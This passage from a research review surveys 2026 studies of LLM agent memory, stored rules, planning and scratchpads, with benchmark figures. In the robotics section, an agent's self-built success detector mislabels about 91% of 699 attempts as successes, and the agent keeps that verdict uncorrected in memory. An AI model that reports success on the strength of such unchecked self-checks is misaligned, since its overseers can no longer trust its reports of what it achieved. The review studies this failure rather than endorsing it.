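Stored rules had a much less reliable effect. ExpeL did well on AlfWorld with Qwen and Gemma, but with Llama it solved 7.2% of the tasks, about a quarter of what Llama solved without memory. Abstraction memory did worse than trajectory memory in seven of the nine settings, and so did joint memory, which gave the agent access to the same kind of records plus the rules. A record of a run can mislead an agent that copies it blindly, but a rule inferred from the run also includes a judgment about why the run went well or badly, and that judgment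 may be wrong.

### How a wrong rule comes back

Wang and colleagues suggest that wrong rules can also lead to new wrong rules, which they call error reproduction. In an invented example, a model writes the rule "look for the microwave in the cabinets", and agents that read it open every cabinet first. Some still finish the task because they later come across the microwave on the counter, and the harness stores those runs as successes. When the model next looks for a pattern in successful runs, it finds cabinet searches in many of them and writes a new rule that recommends searching the cabinets. Deleting the first rule would leave the second rule in memory, along with the runs that the first rule influenced. An agent's own mistakes can also cause trouble while they remain in the context of a single run, but here the error passes from one task to the next.

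The probability that one round of rule-writing saves a bad rule by this route is q × α × η, where q is the chance that the model draws on a run that had a bad rule in its context, α is the chance that it then writes another bad rule, and η is the chance that the harness saves it. With q = 0.5, α = 0.4 and η = 0.5, one round in ten would add a bad rule. A harness can lower the risk at each point, for example by leaving out runs made under suspect rules or by checking new rules before saving them. Wang and colleagues don't claim that errors must accumulate over time.

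Their direct evidence for the chain is weak. They flagged a rule as bad if the success rate of agents that retrieved it was at least five points lower than that of agents that did not. In most of six settings, rules that came from runs with a flagged rule in the context were flagged more often, by as much as 55 points for Llama on AlfWorld. But agents may retrieve certain rules mainly on difficult tasks, which would make those rules and the rules derived from them look bad even if no error passed between them. The researchers also lacked the group sizes needed to judge how certain the differences were.

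There is stronger evidence that keeping rules hurts performance. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of their method, one that discarded the model's advice after each task and one that saved it for later retrieval. Discarding the advice worked better in all four settings they tried. On AlfWorld, Llama scored 54.7% when the advice was discarded and 26.7% when it was saved, while Qwen scored 96.0% and 92.7%. The comparison cannot show whether bad rules led to new bad rules, since agents that kept retrieving the same bad rule would also do worse.

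### What throwing the advice away leaves open

In anti-persistence, a small selection program chooses how the agent uses its records. It can pass them on unchanged, or have the model extract action patterns from successes, a broader strategy from successes, or warnings from failures. For each option, the program averages the results on similar past tasks, subtracts a small penalty for any extra model call, and adds a bonus of c√(ln N / n), where N is the number of similar tasks it looked up and n is the number on which it used that option. In a constructed example with c = 0.5 and N = 10, warnings had an average of 0.65 after two uses and a bonus of 0.54, and their total of 1.19 was the highest of the four options. The bonus keeps the program from dropping an option after one or two bad results.

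The method scored highest in seven of the nine settings and used the fewest model calls on average among the four memory designs. Still, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that discarded advice leaves traces, because the record of the run it influenced stays in memory. If the advice was bad, the model can infer it again from that record. The method also depends on retrieving the right records, and it was tested on only three text-based benchmarks.

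It also gives up good rules along with bad ones. In a separate test on 30 tasks in simulated apps, Qwen solved 23% without stored skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. That is about five more tasks with correct skills and one fewer with wrong ones. Screening rules for quality might keep the gains, but the results so far are mixed. When GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, screened each new rule before abstraction memory saved it, success on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%, but adding the screened rules to anti-persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

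The remedy has the same weakness as Smallville's retrieval score when a commitment is made in passing. A customer's request not to be phoned, for example, has an effect only if the harness retrieves the conversation that contains it. These benchmarks could not reveal that weakness.

### A success detector that was almost always wrong

Agents can store lessons about what counts as success. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents wrote control programs for robots, ran them, and carried a library of code and written notes from task to task. In one condition, the agents practised in simulation without a judge to report whether they had succeeded, so each agent had to build its own success detector.

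In one run, Claude Opus 5, a far stronger model than those Huang's team had tested, built its detector in the first session. The agent adjusted it on sixteen practice attempts. Only three of these were failures, and nothing had moved in any of the three, so the sample had no example of a robot moving an object but placing it wrong. The detector later labeled 699 attempts successful, and about 91% of those labels were wrong. Its verdict also determined when an attempt stopped, so 637 attempts ended without the robot trying another grasp. The agent had saved the verdict in its memory as a fact, and every later session inherited it.

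The run scored 4.6%, while two runs with the same set-up but without this detector scored 15.5% and 23.6%. The detector may not account for the whole difference, because runs in these experiments often differ widely by chance. Two identical runs of another model ended 20.9 points apart. But the detector's errors are documented, and the agent did not correct them for the rest of the run. This is the clearest case so far of an agent failing to notice a false entry in its own record.

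Smaller mistakes became rules in the same way on a physical robot. Claude Fable 5.1 decided during practice that the arm could reach no farther than 0.49 metres. That was true with the gripper vertical, but tilting it by 15 degrees extends the reach to 0.56 metres. The agent failed both test scenes that lay beyond its limit. The researchers examined 116 failed or partly failed tests from three models. In 87 of them, the program had stopped at a limit, rule or motion that the agent had chosen itself, typically after a single incident.

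A library could also raise scores. On the hardest set of simulated tasks in *SEAR*, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 46.9% with no library, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with one written by Opus 5. Sol's own library held mostly recipes for locating particular objects, and the agent kept adjusting old thresholds after they had failed in a new scene. As in the tests with apps, the content of the lessons mattered more than having a memory at all.

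### Repairs that have to last

Most of these experiments count how many tasks an agent solves. Consistency also requires that an agent doesn't later repeat a mistake it has corrected. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, measured this by giving agents the same tasks on three separate occasions. Their method, Self-Direction, begins like Reflexion, with the model reviewing its own failed attempt. The model then turns the review into at most 24 short training examples, which the harness uses to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights loaded on top of the unchanged model. Each adapter takes up about 85 megabytes and trains in about 1.5 minutes. The harness keeps a library of adapters and, after a failure, loads the one trained on the task most similar to the current one.

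Kansal and colleagues collected 185 tasks that their main agent, running on Qwen3.6-27B, had failed. The tasks were research questions (GAIA), work in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and office tasks (Claw-Eval). On each of three occasions, the agent got up to two full attempts at each task, either with the adapters or by simply retrying. It solved 18 tasks (9.7%) on all three occasions with simple retries and 35 (18.9%) with adapters. Of the tasks it solved on the first occasion, it solved 67.3% on both later ones with adapters, compared with 42.9% without.

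This is a real gain in run-to-run reliability, and it is more convincing because both agents had the same number of attempts. The gain is uneven, since 13 of the 17 additional tasks came from GAIA and only one from Terminal-Bench. The agent still failed at least once on four fifths of the tasks it had previously failed, even with a lesson trained on that same task.

The three-occasion test did not include written lessons, so it can't show how long the effect of a Reflexion note would last. A separate comparison on GAIA did include them. The agent solved 38.8% of the tasks at first, 55.8% with adapters, and 45.5% with the written reflection in its context. The reflection result is lower than the 49.7% it solved at least once in three independent tries, but three tries take more computation than one reflection and one retry, so this doesn't prove that the note was useless.

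Adapters also have drawbacks. A poorly matched adapter makes the agent worse than it is with none, and an adapter works only with the model it was trained for. People can't read adapters, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument that we can inspect what an agent wants by opening its files doesn't apply to them as it does to written lessons. Kansal and colleagues also describe written lessons as readable and portable between models. Self-Direction also starts only after a grader, a user or the agent's own evaluation has detected the mistake. If the agent has to rely on its own evaluation, a detector that wrongly reports success, like the one in the robot experiments, would prevent the repair from starting.

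## Planners: a full plan in advance against one step at a time

A plan is available to an agent before its first action, whereas a Reflexion note comes after a failed attempt. A plan could keep the agent consistent by settling the order of the work while the context is still short. But an agent that plans everything in advance does so when it knows least about the task, and the plan can keep it consistent only if the agent follows it.

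### One question, two designs

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes full-horizon from single-step planning. A full-horizon agent writes every tool call before the harness runs any of them, so its plan is P ~ π(q), where q is the question and π is the model. A single-step agent is a ReAct agent, which chooses each action after seeing the results of the earlier ones, so a_t ~ π(q, a_1, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}), where a_t is the action at step t and o_t is its result.

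Their example question asks which company has more employees, Google or the parent company of Instagram. A full-horizon agent with access to a structured database might write this plan:

1. Find the entry for Google.
2. Find the entry for Instagram.
3. Follow the "parent company" link from the result of step 2.
4. Compare "employees" for the results of steps 1 and 3.

The plan refers to the result of step 3 by its number because the lookup has not yet returned Meta. The harness runs the calls without prompting the model again. If step 4 fails because the database stores the figure under "employee_counts", the harness shows the model the question, the calls so far and the error. The model then rewrites the rest of the plan, which here is one corrected call. Otani and colleagues call this lazy replanning.

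A single-step agent looks up Google, reads the result, looks up Instagram, reads that result, and continues until it meets the same error and corrects the call. It has called the model five times, and the full-horizon agent has called it twice. Both agents have the same information when the error occurs, but the single-step agent's model processes it more often. If step 2 had returned the wrong Instagram, the single-step agent could have noticed immediately, whereas the full-horizon agent would have continued because no call had failed.

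### Similar accuracy with fewer tokens

Otani and colleagues compared the designs on 2,044 questions about structured databases and 1,000 tasks that combined up to five HotpotQA questions. They used four models, ran every configuration three times, and kept the prompts and tools the same. The full-horizon agent replanned only when a call returned no valid result. The table shows two typical outcomes and the largest gap in each direction.

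| Question set and model | Accuracy, full plan | Accuracy, step by step | Input tokens, step by step ÷ full plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro, GPT-5-mini | 90.1% | 91.2% | 4.6 |
| GrailQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.5% | 72.6% | 2.0 |
| GraphQ, Gemini-3-Flash | 74.9% | 57.7% | 3.5 |
| Combined HotpotQA, Qwen3-235B | 51.7% | 61.5% | 1.4 |

Planning in advance typically used a third to half as many tokens as planning one step at a time. The saving was greatest on KQA Pro, where the prompt describes 27 tools and the single-step agent has to process all the descriptions before every action.

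To see whether harder questions favour one design, the researchers drew each question's correct solution as a graph of tool calls. Depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent calls, and breadth is the total number of calls divided by the depth. The Google question has four calls and a longest chain of three, so its depth is 3 and its breadth 4/3. In a regression, accuracy fell as either measure rose, but in most settings it fell about equally for both designs.

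Otani and colleagues also weakened the tools. In the database tasks they turned off the software that matches "employees" to "employee_counts", and in the HotpotQA tasks they limited the search tool to its top result instead of the top ten. Most accuracy losses were small and similar for both designs. An exception was Gemini-3-Flash, which lost 19.0 points on HotpotQA when it worked step by step and 6.5 with a full plan. It often got stuck when working step by step, repeating a call with identical arguments in 66.9% of tasks, compared with 13.9% with a full plan. Otani and colleagues conjecture that having to write a complete route to the goal leads the model to change its approach, while choosing only the next action makes it more likely to try the same one again.

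That is modest evidence that a plan can stop one kind of inconsistency within a task. The claim of equal accuracy calls for more caution, because finding no consistent difference doesn't prove that there is none. On HotpotQA, where answers come from free text, two of the four models did significantly better when they planned one step at a time. The tests also covered only short, well-defined questions with stable data, and the tool faults were mismatches and missed search results rather than outages. Otani and colleagues accept that step-by-step planning may still be better for exploratory work.

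### Whether models can write valid plans

A plan is valid if each action is possible when its turn comes and the last one achieves the goal. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues questioned whether language models can produce valid plans unaided in classical planning, where a program can check every step against formal rules. *ACPBench* (2024) continued that line of testing.

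Recent scores come from looser tests, so they cannot settle that dispute. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on writing complete plans for 1,109 tasks, and a language-model judge decided whether each plan was sound. The judge accepted GPT-4o's plans for 19.5% of the tasks and GPT-5's for 74.5%. Both models are now old, but the gap between them suggests that planning ability has grown quickly.

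Adding irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones made plans written in advance much less accurate. GPT-5's share of correct plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, while its accuracy in choosing the next few actions from a partly completed run fell only from 85.3% to 78.7%. A step-by-step agent would not necessarily finish more tasks, because it has to make many such choices correctly in a row.

Lazy replanning, in which an agent replans only after an error, would miss failures that produce no error message. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 327 shopping tasks that required them to search for suitable tools among 1,665. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks, but only 11.4% when the researchers blocked every route except the longest. Agents were especially vulnerable when a tool failed without an explicit error signal.

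Models also struggle to recognise when no valid plan exists. In Sun's tests, GPT-5 refused 80% of tasks with contradictory requirements but only 40% of those that lacked necessary information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of tasks that were missing a required tool. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports that even the models that were best at detecting unsolvable tasks missed most of them. It suggests overconfidence as a cause, since the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan and rarely checked their beliefs about the situation.

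### What a better plan adds

Sun and colleagues also tested whether plans improve execution, using 200 tasks each from ToolSandbox, a simulated tool environment, and τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The agent either acted directly, wrote a plan and followed it, or revised the same plan after a critique and followed the revision. ToolSandbox scores are percentages that show how closely a run resembles a reference run, and τ²-bench scores are average rewards.

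| Benchmark and model | Direct | Plan first | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, GPT-4o | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 |
| ToolSandbox, Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 |
| ToolSandbox, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| τ²-bench, Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Planning first helped in five of the six settings, though by as little as half a point, and hurt Qwen on ToolSandbox. The revision helped every time. But a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the critiques and was told not to leak hidden information about the task, which suggests it had some of that information. The gain from revision may therefore partly reflect the advantage that Huang's team identified in experiments where the harness has access to the answer.

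A separate test without an outside critic supports the same conclusion. When Qwen3-VL-235B reviewed its own work without a list of typical errors, its share of correct complete plans rose from 29.3% to 35.3%, but its accuracy in choosing the next few actions fell from 78.0% to 67.3%.

### Separating the planner from the executor

Some harnesses give planning and execution to separate model calls, each with its own context. One attraction is control, since a supervisor can check a finished plan, estimate its cost and approve it before any action has an effect (*Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, 2025). Like Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument about readable files, this control depends on the executor doing what the plan says.

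Separating planning from action can also lose information. *Decoupling Reasoning from Action*, a study published on the ICLR 2026 conference website, tested GPT-4o on MCPBench, a benchmark of tool use, with 6 to 25 distractors. An agent that planned and acted in one context scored 5.95 on dependency awareness, which concerns how one step relies on another, while fully separated roles scored 5.67. The single context also scored higher on tool parameter accuracy, at 8.08 against 7.12. Separate roles coped better with scale, as their response time worsened 1.38-fold, compared with 3.24-fold for the single context. The difference in dependency awareness is small, and the evidence comes from one 2024 model.

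A separate planner can also be a stronger model than the one carrying out the plan. In *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026), Qwen3-Coder-30B tried to fix software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues. It solved 42.8% with no plan, 48.2% with its own plan and 57.8% with a plan written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The planner could explore the code for up to 500 turns before the executor began, so its plan may have included part of the solution as well as the order of the steps.

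Thangarajah and colleagues claim more broadly that models learn the planning habits of the harness that supplied their training examples. One model, Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, solved 49.7% of the tasks in OpenHands, the harness behind its training data, but 20.4% in the much simpler mini-swe-agent. All four specially trained models did worse in at least one unfamiliar harness. The researchers argue that the special training is the cause, because the base models without it varied less.

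In percentage points that is true, but one base model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 29.0% to 8.0% between its best and worst harness. That is a 72% drop, proportionally larger than for three of the four trained models. Some failures were also unrelated to planning. One model scored 8.4% in the OpenCode harness because OpenCode could not read its tool calls.

To test their explanation, the researchers trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful Claude Code runs, each containing a plan and its execution. With its own plans, the trained model scored 7.6 points higher than the untrained one in Claude Code, 5.2 higher in mini-swe-agent and 2.0 higher in OpenCode. Some of the benefit therefore carried over to the other two harnesses, though the OpenCode gain amounts to ten tasks out of 500. Planning conventions plausibly explain part of the gaps between harnesses, but these results don't establish how much.

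### Whether agents follow their plans

Several studies now measure plan adherence directly. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for fixing software bugs. Its standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and validate the patch. Their compliance score is the cube root of the product of three fractions:

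- Coverage is the share of the planned phases that the agent carried out.
- Order is the share of phases that it began in the right sequence.
- Fidelity falls below 1 when the agent does kinds of work that the plan doesn't mention.

An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits covers two of the four phases and also gets 2/4 for order. If it does nothing outside the plan, its score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.63. An agent that completes all four phases but tries to reproduce the bug before it finds the code scores (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.91.

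Compliance with the plan was significantly higher on solved tasks for only two of the four models. GPT-5 mini tended to comply more on the tasks it failed, though the difference was not significant. This was because it skipped the reproduction step on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Deviating from the plan can therefore be good judgment.

High compliance may also have little to do with the plan. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, Devstral-small still went through most of the same phases in order. When they told it to patch before reproducing the bug, it often reproduced the bug first, so its training seems to have mattered more than the instruction.

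Still, all four models solved fewer tasks without the standard plan. A plan with a missing phase could be worse than no plan, but DeepSeek-R1 failed some of these runs because it wrote malformed tool calls. Repeating the plan every five steps raised success for all four models. Only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely as a result, so the reminders must have helped the others in some other way, perhaps by bringing them back to the repair task.

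Even with the same plan, results varied between runs. Over three runs of each of 497 tasks, GPT-5 mini had the same outcome every time on 401, and DeepSeek-R1 on 287.

The harness gave these agents their plan. A plan that an agent writes itself is closer to a commitment, and *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested that case with three newer models. Each model wrote a plan, and a ReAct agent running on the same model received it in its context. A program checked whether the agent had carried out every checkable step in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between.

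On three of the four benchmarks, agents kept to the plan in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model. On AlfWorld, they kept to plans of four or five steps in 37% to 50% of runs, plans of six or seven steps in 5% to 21%, and longer plans almost never. Some decline is inevitable, since an agent that carries out each step with a probability of 85% completes a five-step plan 44% of the time and a ten-step plan 20% of the time. The decline on AlfWorld was steeper than this.

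The test is strict, and adherence is hard to judge. On 100 sampled runs, the program agreed with two human annotators about as much as they agreed with each other, but that agreement was low (κ of about 0.35, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

Oota and colleagues then made the harness enforce the plan. In one version, the agent followed a complete plan without replanning. In another, it carried out one step at a time and revised the rest of the plan if necessary. The table gives the percentage of AlfWorld tasks solved.

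| Model | No plan | Plan in context only | Enforced, no replanning | Enforced, replanning after steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 53.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 66.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 11.2 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 55.0 |

Adding a plan to the context barely helped, and enforcing it helped Gemma a great deal but Qwen hardly at all. Revising the plan after each step improved results for all three models in this game, where the agent has to discover where things are, but on SWE-bench Verified, Qwen and Gemma did better with the unrevised plan. DeepSeek's rise from 48% to 92% on AlfWorld, the study's most striking result, comes from a design that tries several plans and picks the best run, so it also reflects the extra attempts.

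With enforcement, the harness's control program makes the agent follow the steps in order. This helps with task tracking, but the program can enforce only what the plan contains. If the plan includes a step such as asking a customer for confirmation, an agent that skips it would fail under the judge's instructions in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), where a skipped step is a failure even when the final result is correct.

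## A notepad tested on 396 tasks and ten models

A planner writes most of its text before the work begins, while a scratchpad lets an agent record what it finds as it works. Khanal and colleagues tested a simple scratchpad in *Beyond pass@1* and reported in the abstract that memory scaffolds "universally hurt long-horizon performance across all 10 models". Other researchers found clear gains from memory in the same year. Differences between the designs tested explain much of the disagreement.

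### The tasks and how success falls with length

Khanal and colleagues sorted their 396 tasks into four lengths by how long a person would need, with the longest taking two hours or more. The tasks covered software engineering, web research and document processing, with 33 for each combination of length and field. Ten open-weight models, from Llama 3.1 8B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, tried every task three times with the scratchpad and three times without. Of the 23,760 planned runs, 23,392 went into the results.

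Besides pass@1, the share of tasks solved outright, the paper reports a graceful degradation score (GDS), which gives partial credit for finished subtasks. In one long coding task, the agent gets a web application with four unprotected addresses. It has to add a login, write code that issues digital passes, write code that checks them, and make all four addresses refuse anyone without a pass. Suppose each of these jobs earns a quarter of the credit. An agent that finishes three of them gets a GDS of 0.75 but a pass@1 of 0 for that run.

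The table shows averages over the ten models without the scratchpad.

| Measure | Short | Medium | Long | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved outright | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| GDS, all tasks | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| GDS, software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| GDS, web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| GDS, document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

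Success rates drop mainly in software engineering. The time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how hard it is for an agent. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a coding task that takes as long needs 15 to 25.

Khanal and colleagues also claim that success falls faster with task length than it would if errors at each step were independent. If they were independent, a model that solves a share p of short tasks should solve p⁴ of tasks four times as long. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33% on long ones, but it solved 22.2%. Of the ten models, however, only Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air did worse than predicted on long tasks. Mistral 24B solved 62.6%, compared with a predicted 29.5%. On medium tasks, where the formula is p², six models did worse than predicted, so the evidence for compounding errors is mixed.

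The variance amplification factor, one of two further metrics concerning stability, divides the variance of success on the two longer groups of tasks by the variance on the two shorter ones. It was 2.60 for MiniMax M2.5 and 0.26 for Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers treat a high value as a sign of capability. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and it is largest when p is one half. MiniMax's success rate fell from 93.9% on the shorter tasks to 83.2% on the longer ones, and those two rates alone give a ratio of 0.140 to 0.057, or about 2.4. The factor therefore mostly restates the success rates and gives little information about whether a model gets the same result when it repeats a task.

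The meltdown onset point is meant to mark the step at which an agent's behaviour becomes erratic. It uses the entropy, or variety, of the last five tool calls and counts a meltdown only when this exceeds 1.711 bits. Five calls exceed that level if they include at least four different ones, which can also happen when an agent is working normally. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 had the highest meltdown rates on very long tasks (19% and 13%) as well as the best scores. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies, but the researchers have not yet checked the measure against runs labelled by people.

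### What the scratchpad added

In the memory condition, the agent had one extra tool, which saved a note. The harness then placed every saved note in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the model's input, on every later turn. The setup was otherwise the same as the plain ReAct loop. The model still received the conversation history, so each note repeated information already in its input, in a more prominent place.

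The table gives the GDS on long and very long tasks combined, from the largest loss to the smallest, with the paper's verdict on each model.

| Model | Change | Verdict | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.14 | hurts | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Mistral 24B | −0.13 | hurts | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 30B | −0.08 | hurts | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Mistral Nemo | −0.06 | hurts | 0.26 | 0.20 |
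| DeepSeek V3 | −0.03 | neutral | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | −0.03 | hurts | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | hurts | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.02 | neutral | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.01 | neutral | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.00 | neutral | 0.88 | 0.88 |

No model improved with the notes, and the average change was −0.05. If the notes made no difference, ten results at or below zero would be surprising, so it is credible that they do slight harm on average.

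"Universally" is too strong a word for these results. Khanal and colleagues define a neutral result as a change of at most 0.03 in either direction. They label DeepSeek V3's loss neutral but count the same loss as harm for GLM-4.5 Air and Llama 3.3 70B. Unrounded figures might explain the difference, but by the stated rule six models were unaffected and four did worse. Pass rates for each length of task have margins of error of roughly 4 to 10 points, so a loss of 0.03 could easily be chance.

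The notepad also hurt different models in the paper's two experiments. In a pilot with 19 tasks, Llama 3.3 70B lost 0.13 on the longer tasks, compared with 0.03 in the full study. Mistral Nemo gained 0.05 in the pilot but lost 0.06 in the full study.

The researchers say the notepad mainly hurts mid-tier models, which can use it but cannot handle its overhead. This explanation depends on counting Kimi K2.5 as mid-tier. Elsewhere in the paper, they place Kimi in the "frontier cluster" with DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 because it solved about 80% of the very long tasks. If Kimi is a frontier model, one of the three strongest models suffered the largest loss, and the explanation no longer fits.

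### What notes cost in steps and tokens

Overhead may still be the cause. Each note uses a tool call that could have gone to the task, and the growing scratchpad lengthens every later prompt. Khanal and colleagues give the step limit as 50 in one place and 70 in another, but they also stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens.

An invented example shows how taking notes can leave fewer steps for the task under that cap. Suppose each working step adds 500 tokens to the history, and the cap counts everything the model reads at every step, including text it has read before. After n steps the total is 500 × n(n + 1)/2, which passes 120,000 on step 22, so the agent gets 21 steps. Now suppose it spends every fifth step on a note, which adds 100 tokens to the history and 100 to the system prompt. It gets 22 steps, but four of them are notes, leaving 18 for the task. Successful runs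 on the login task typically take 15 to 25 steps, so losing three could cause a run to fail.

If a separate program had written the same notes, the agent would still have had 21 working steps, since the text itself adds little. Most of the overhead in this example comes from making the agent stop to write. The experiment cannot confirm this, because it compared only two harnesses and did not test the note calls and the extra text separately.

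### A second agent that decides when to speak

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, moved the writing to another model. The Meta team starts from a failure they call behavioural state decay, in which information stops influencing an agent's decisions even though it may still be in the context. For example, an agent may see a command fail and later try nearly the same one again.

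Their memory agent runs beside the acting agent and reads the task, the last eight messages and its own memory bank. At every step it does two things:

1. It edits the bank, which holds stable facts such as requirements and file paths, a record of attempts and their outcomes, and a private progress note that the acting agent never sees. It can also delete entries that are out of date or wrong.
2. It decides whether to send the acting agent a short reminder or stay silent. A reminder appears only in the next call.

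With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45.9% of 85 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 37.6%, a gain of seven tasks. On the 278 customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, its score rose from 55.0% to 61.8%. The researchers then changed one part of the design at a time and got these results on τ²-bench, in percent.

| Version | Airline | Retail | Telecom | All tasks |
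|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 68.0 | 49.1 | 55.3 | 55.0 |
| Reminder when the memory agent chooses | 78.0 | 57.0 | 57.9 | 61.2 |
| Reminder at every step | 72.0 | 58.8 | 59.6 | 61.5 |
| Whole bank at every step | 74.0 | 52.6 | 57.9 | 58.6 |
| Reminder, but no bank | 62.0 | 54.4 | 66.7 | 60.8 |
| Mem0, a general memory tool | 68.0 | 59.6 | 58.8 | 60.8 |

The version that shows the whole bank at every step is the closest to Khanal's scratchpad, and it beat the agent without memory by 3.6 points. So showing the model all the notes on every turn does not always hurt performance. Here, though, the acting agent spent no steps writing notes, and a strong model chose and maintained them.

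It is much less certain that staying silent helps. Wu and colleagues prefer the selective version because it has the best average when the three domains count equally. But over all tasks, it solved about one fewer than the version that always sends a reminder, and about one more than Mem0. Their two results for the full system on retail (58.8% and 57.0%) differ by two tasks, so gaps of about one task mean little.

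The comparison is also confounded because Opus 4.6 is a stronger model than the Sonnet 4.5 it was advising. Reminders without any stored notes gave most of the gain, which suggests that part of the gain came from a second opinion rather than from memory. When Opus 4.6 was also the acting agent, the gains shrank to 2.4 points on Terminal-Bench (two tasks) and 2.5 points on τ²-bench. The design also adds calls to a leading model at every step, and the agent without memory got no equivalent computation.

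The ability of the model that writes the memory also matters. On a separate set of terminal tasks, an untrained Qwen3.5-27B in this role lowered the average reward from 0.709 to 0.693. After training on examples and then on task outcomes, the same model raised the reward to 0.734.

One airline case bears on whether an agent holds its position under pressure. A customer claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's records showed a regular member. The agent without memory paid compensation on the customer's word, while the memory agent reminded its partner to rely on the records. This is only an anecdote, and the same analysis found cases where the memory agent passed on a guess too confidently. No one tested whether the memory agent would remove a false entry planted in its memory bank.

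### Memory tied to events

The timing of memory is the whole subject of Zhuang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Who Schedules Agent Memory?*. In most systems the acting agent has to notice that it needs a memory, write a search query and wait, so the time for a run is

total time = task time + sum over retrievals of (time to decide and write the query + time to wait).

Their system, MemSidecar, moves this work out of the agent's loop in one of two ways. With "Hooks", a model attaches a condition to a stored entry, and the harness delivers the entry when the condition matches the current request or the agent's next action. For example, the entry "run unit tests before deploying this project" could have a condition that recognises a deployment command. The harness would then show the entry before the command runs, so the agent could still choose a different action.

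With "Foresight", a separate model reads the request and a list of memory topics, predicts up to four queries, and fetches the results while the agent works. If a result is ready eight seconds into the run, an agent that asks for it at six seconds waits two seconds plus a brief check, while one that asks at ten seconds waits only for the check.

Zhuang and colleagues ran the tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and gave the memory work to the much smaller Qwen3-8B. To isolate timing, they gave four methods the same memory store and varied only how the agent accessed it. On MCP-Persona, which scores 724 checkpoints across 173 tasks in simulated personal apps, Mem0's access method scored 35.7%, the one from DeepSeek's harness 39.2%, Hooks 41.2% and Foresight 44.3%. Mem0 took 148.6 seconds per task, DeepSeek's harness 136.8, Foresight 109.7 and Hooks 82.5. The methods ranked the same by score on MemoryArena,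 whose tasks depend on earlier sessions.

More frequent retrieval also helped. When the researchers made Mem0, with its own store, search again at the points where personal information mattered, its score rose from 29.5% to 35.3%, but it used 90% more retrieval tokens and its running time rose from 181 to 330 seconds. Foresight scored higher with about a third as many retrieval tokens.

None of these comparisons includes a run without memory, so they show that timing matters among memory systems but not how much memory adds. The best method completed only 4.8% of MemoryArena's travel-planning tasks.

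Hooks address the trouble Smallville's retrieval score has with commitments made in passing. A Hook for a customer's request not to be phoned could have a condition that matches any outgoing call, whatever the conversation is about. But a model has to write that condition correctly in advance, and each Hook fires at most once per task, so an agent that follows the reminder and then forgets it an hour later would not get another. The harness reminds the agent but does not block the call.

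### Which memory the evidence supports

The designs differ in who writes the notes, what they contain and when the agent sees them.

| Design | Who writes | What is stored | When the agent sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanal's scratchpad | The acting agent, using a step | Its own free-form notes | All of it, on every turn |
| Memory agent of Wu and colleagues | A separate, often stronger model | Facts, and attempts with their outcomes | A reminder, when the memory agent judges it useful |
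| Hooks | A separate, smaller model | Facts, preferences and task progress | When a condition matches a request or planned action |
| Foresight | A separate, smaller model | The same as Hooks | When the agent asks, with results fetched in advance |

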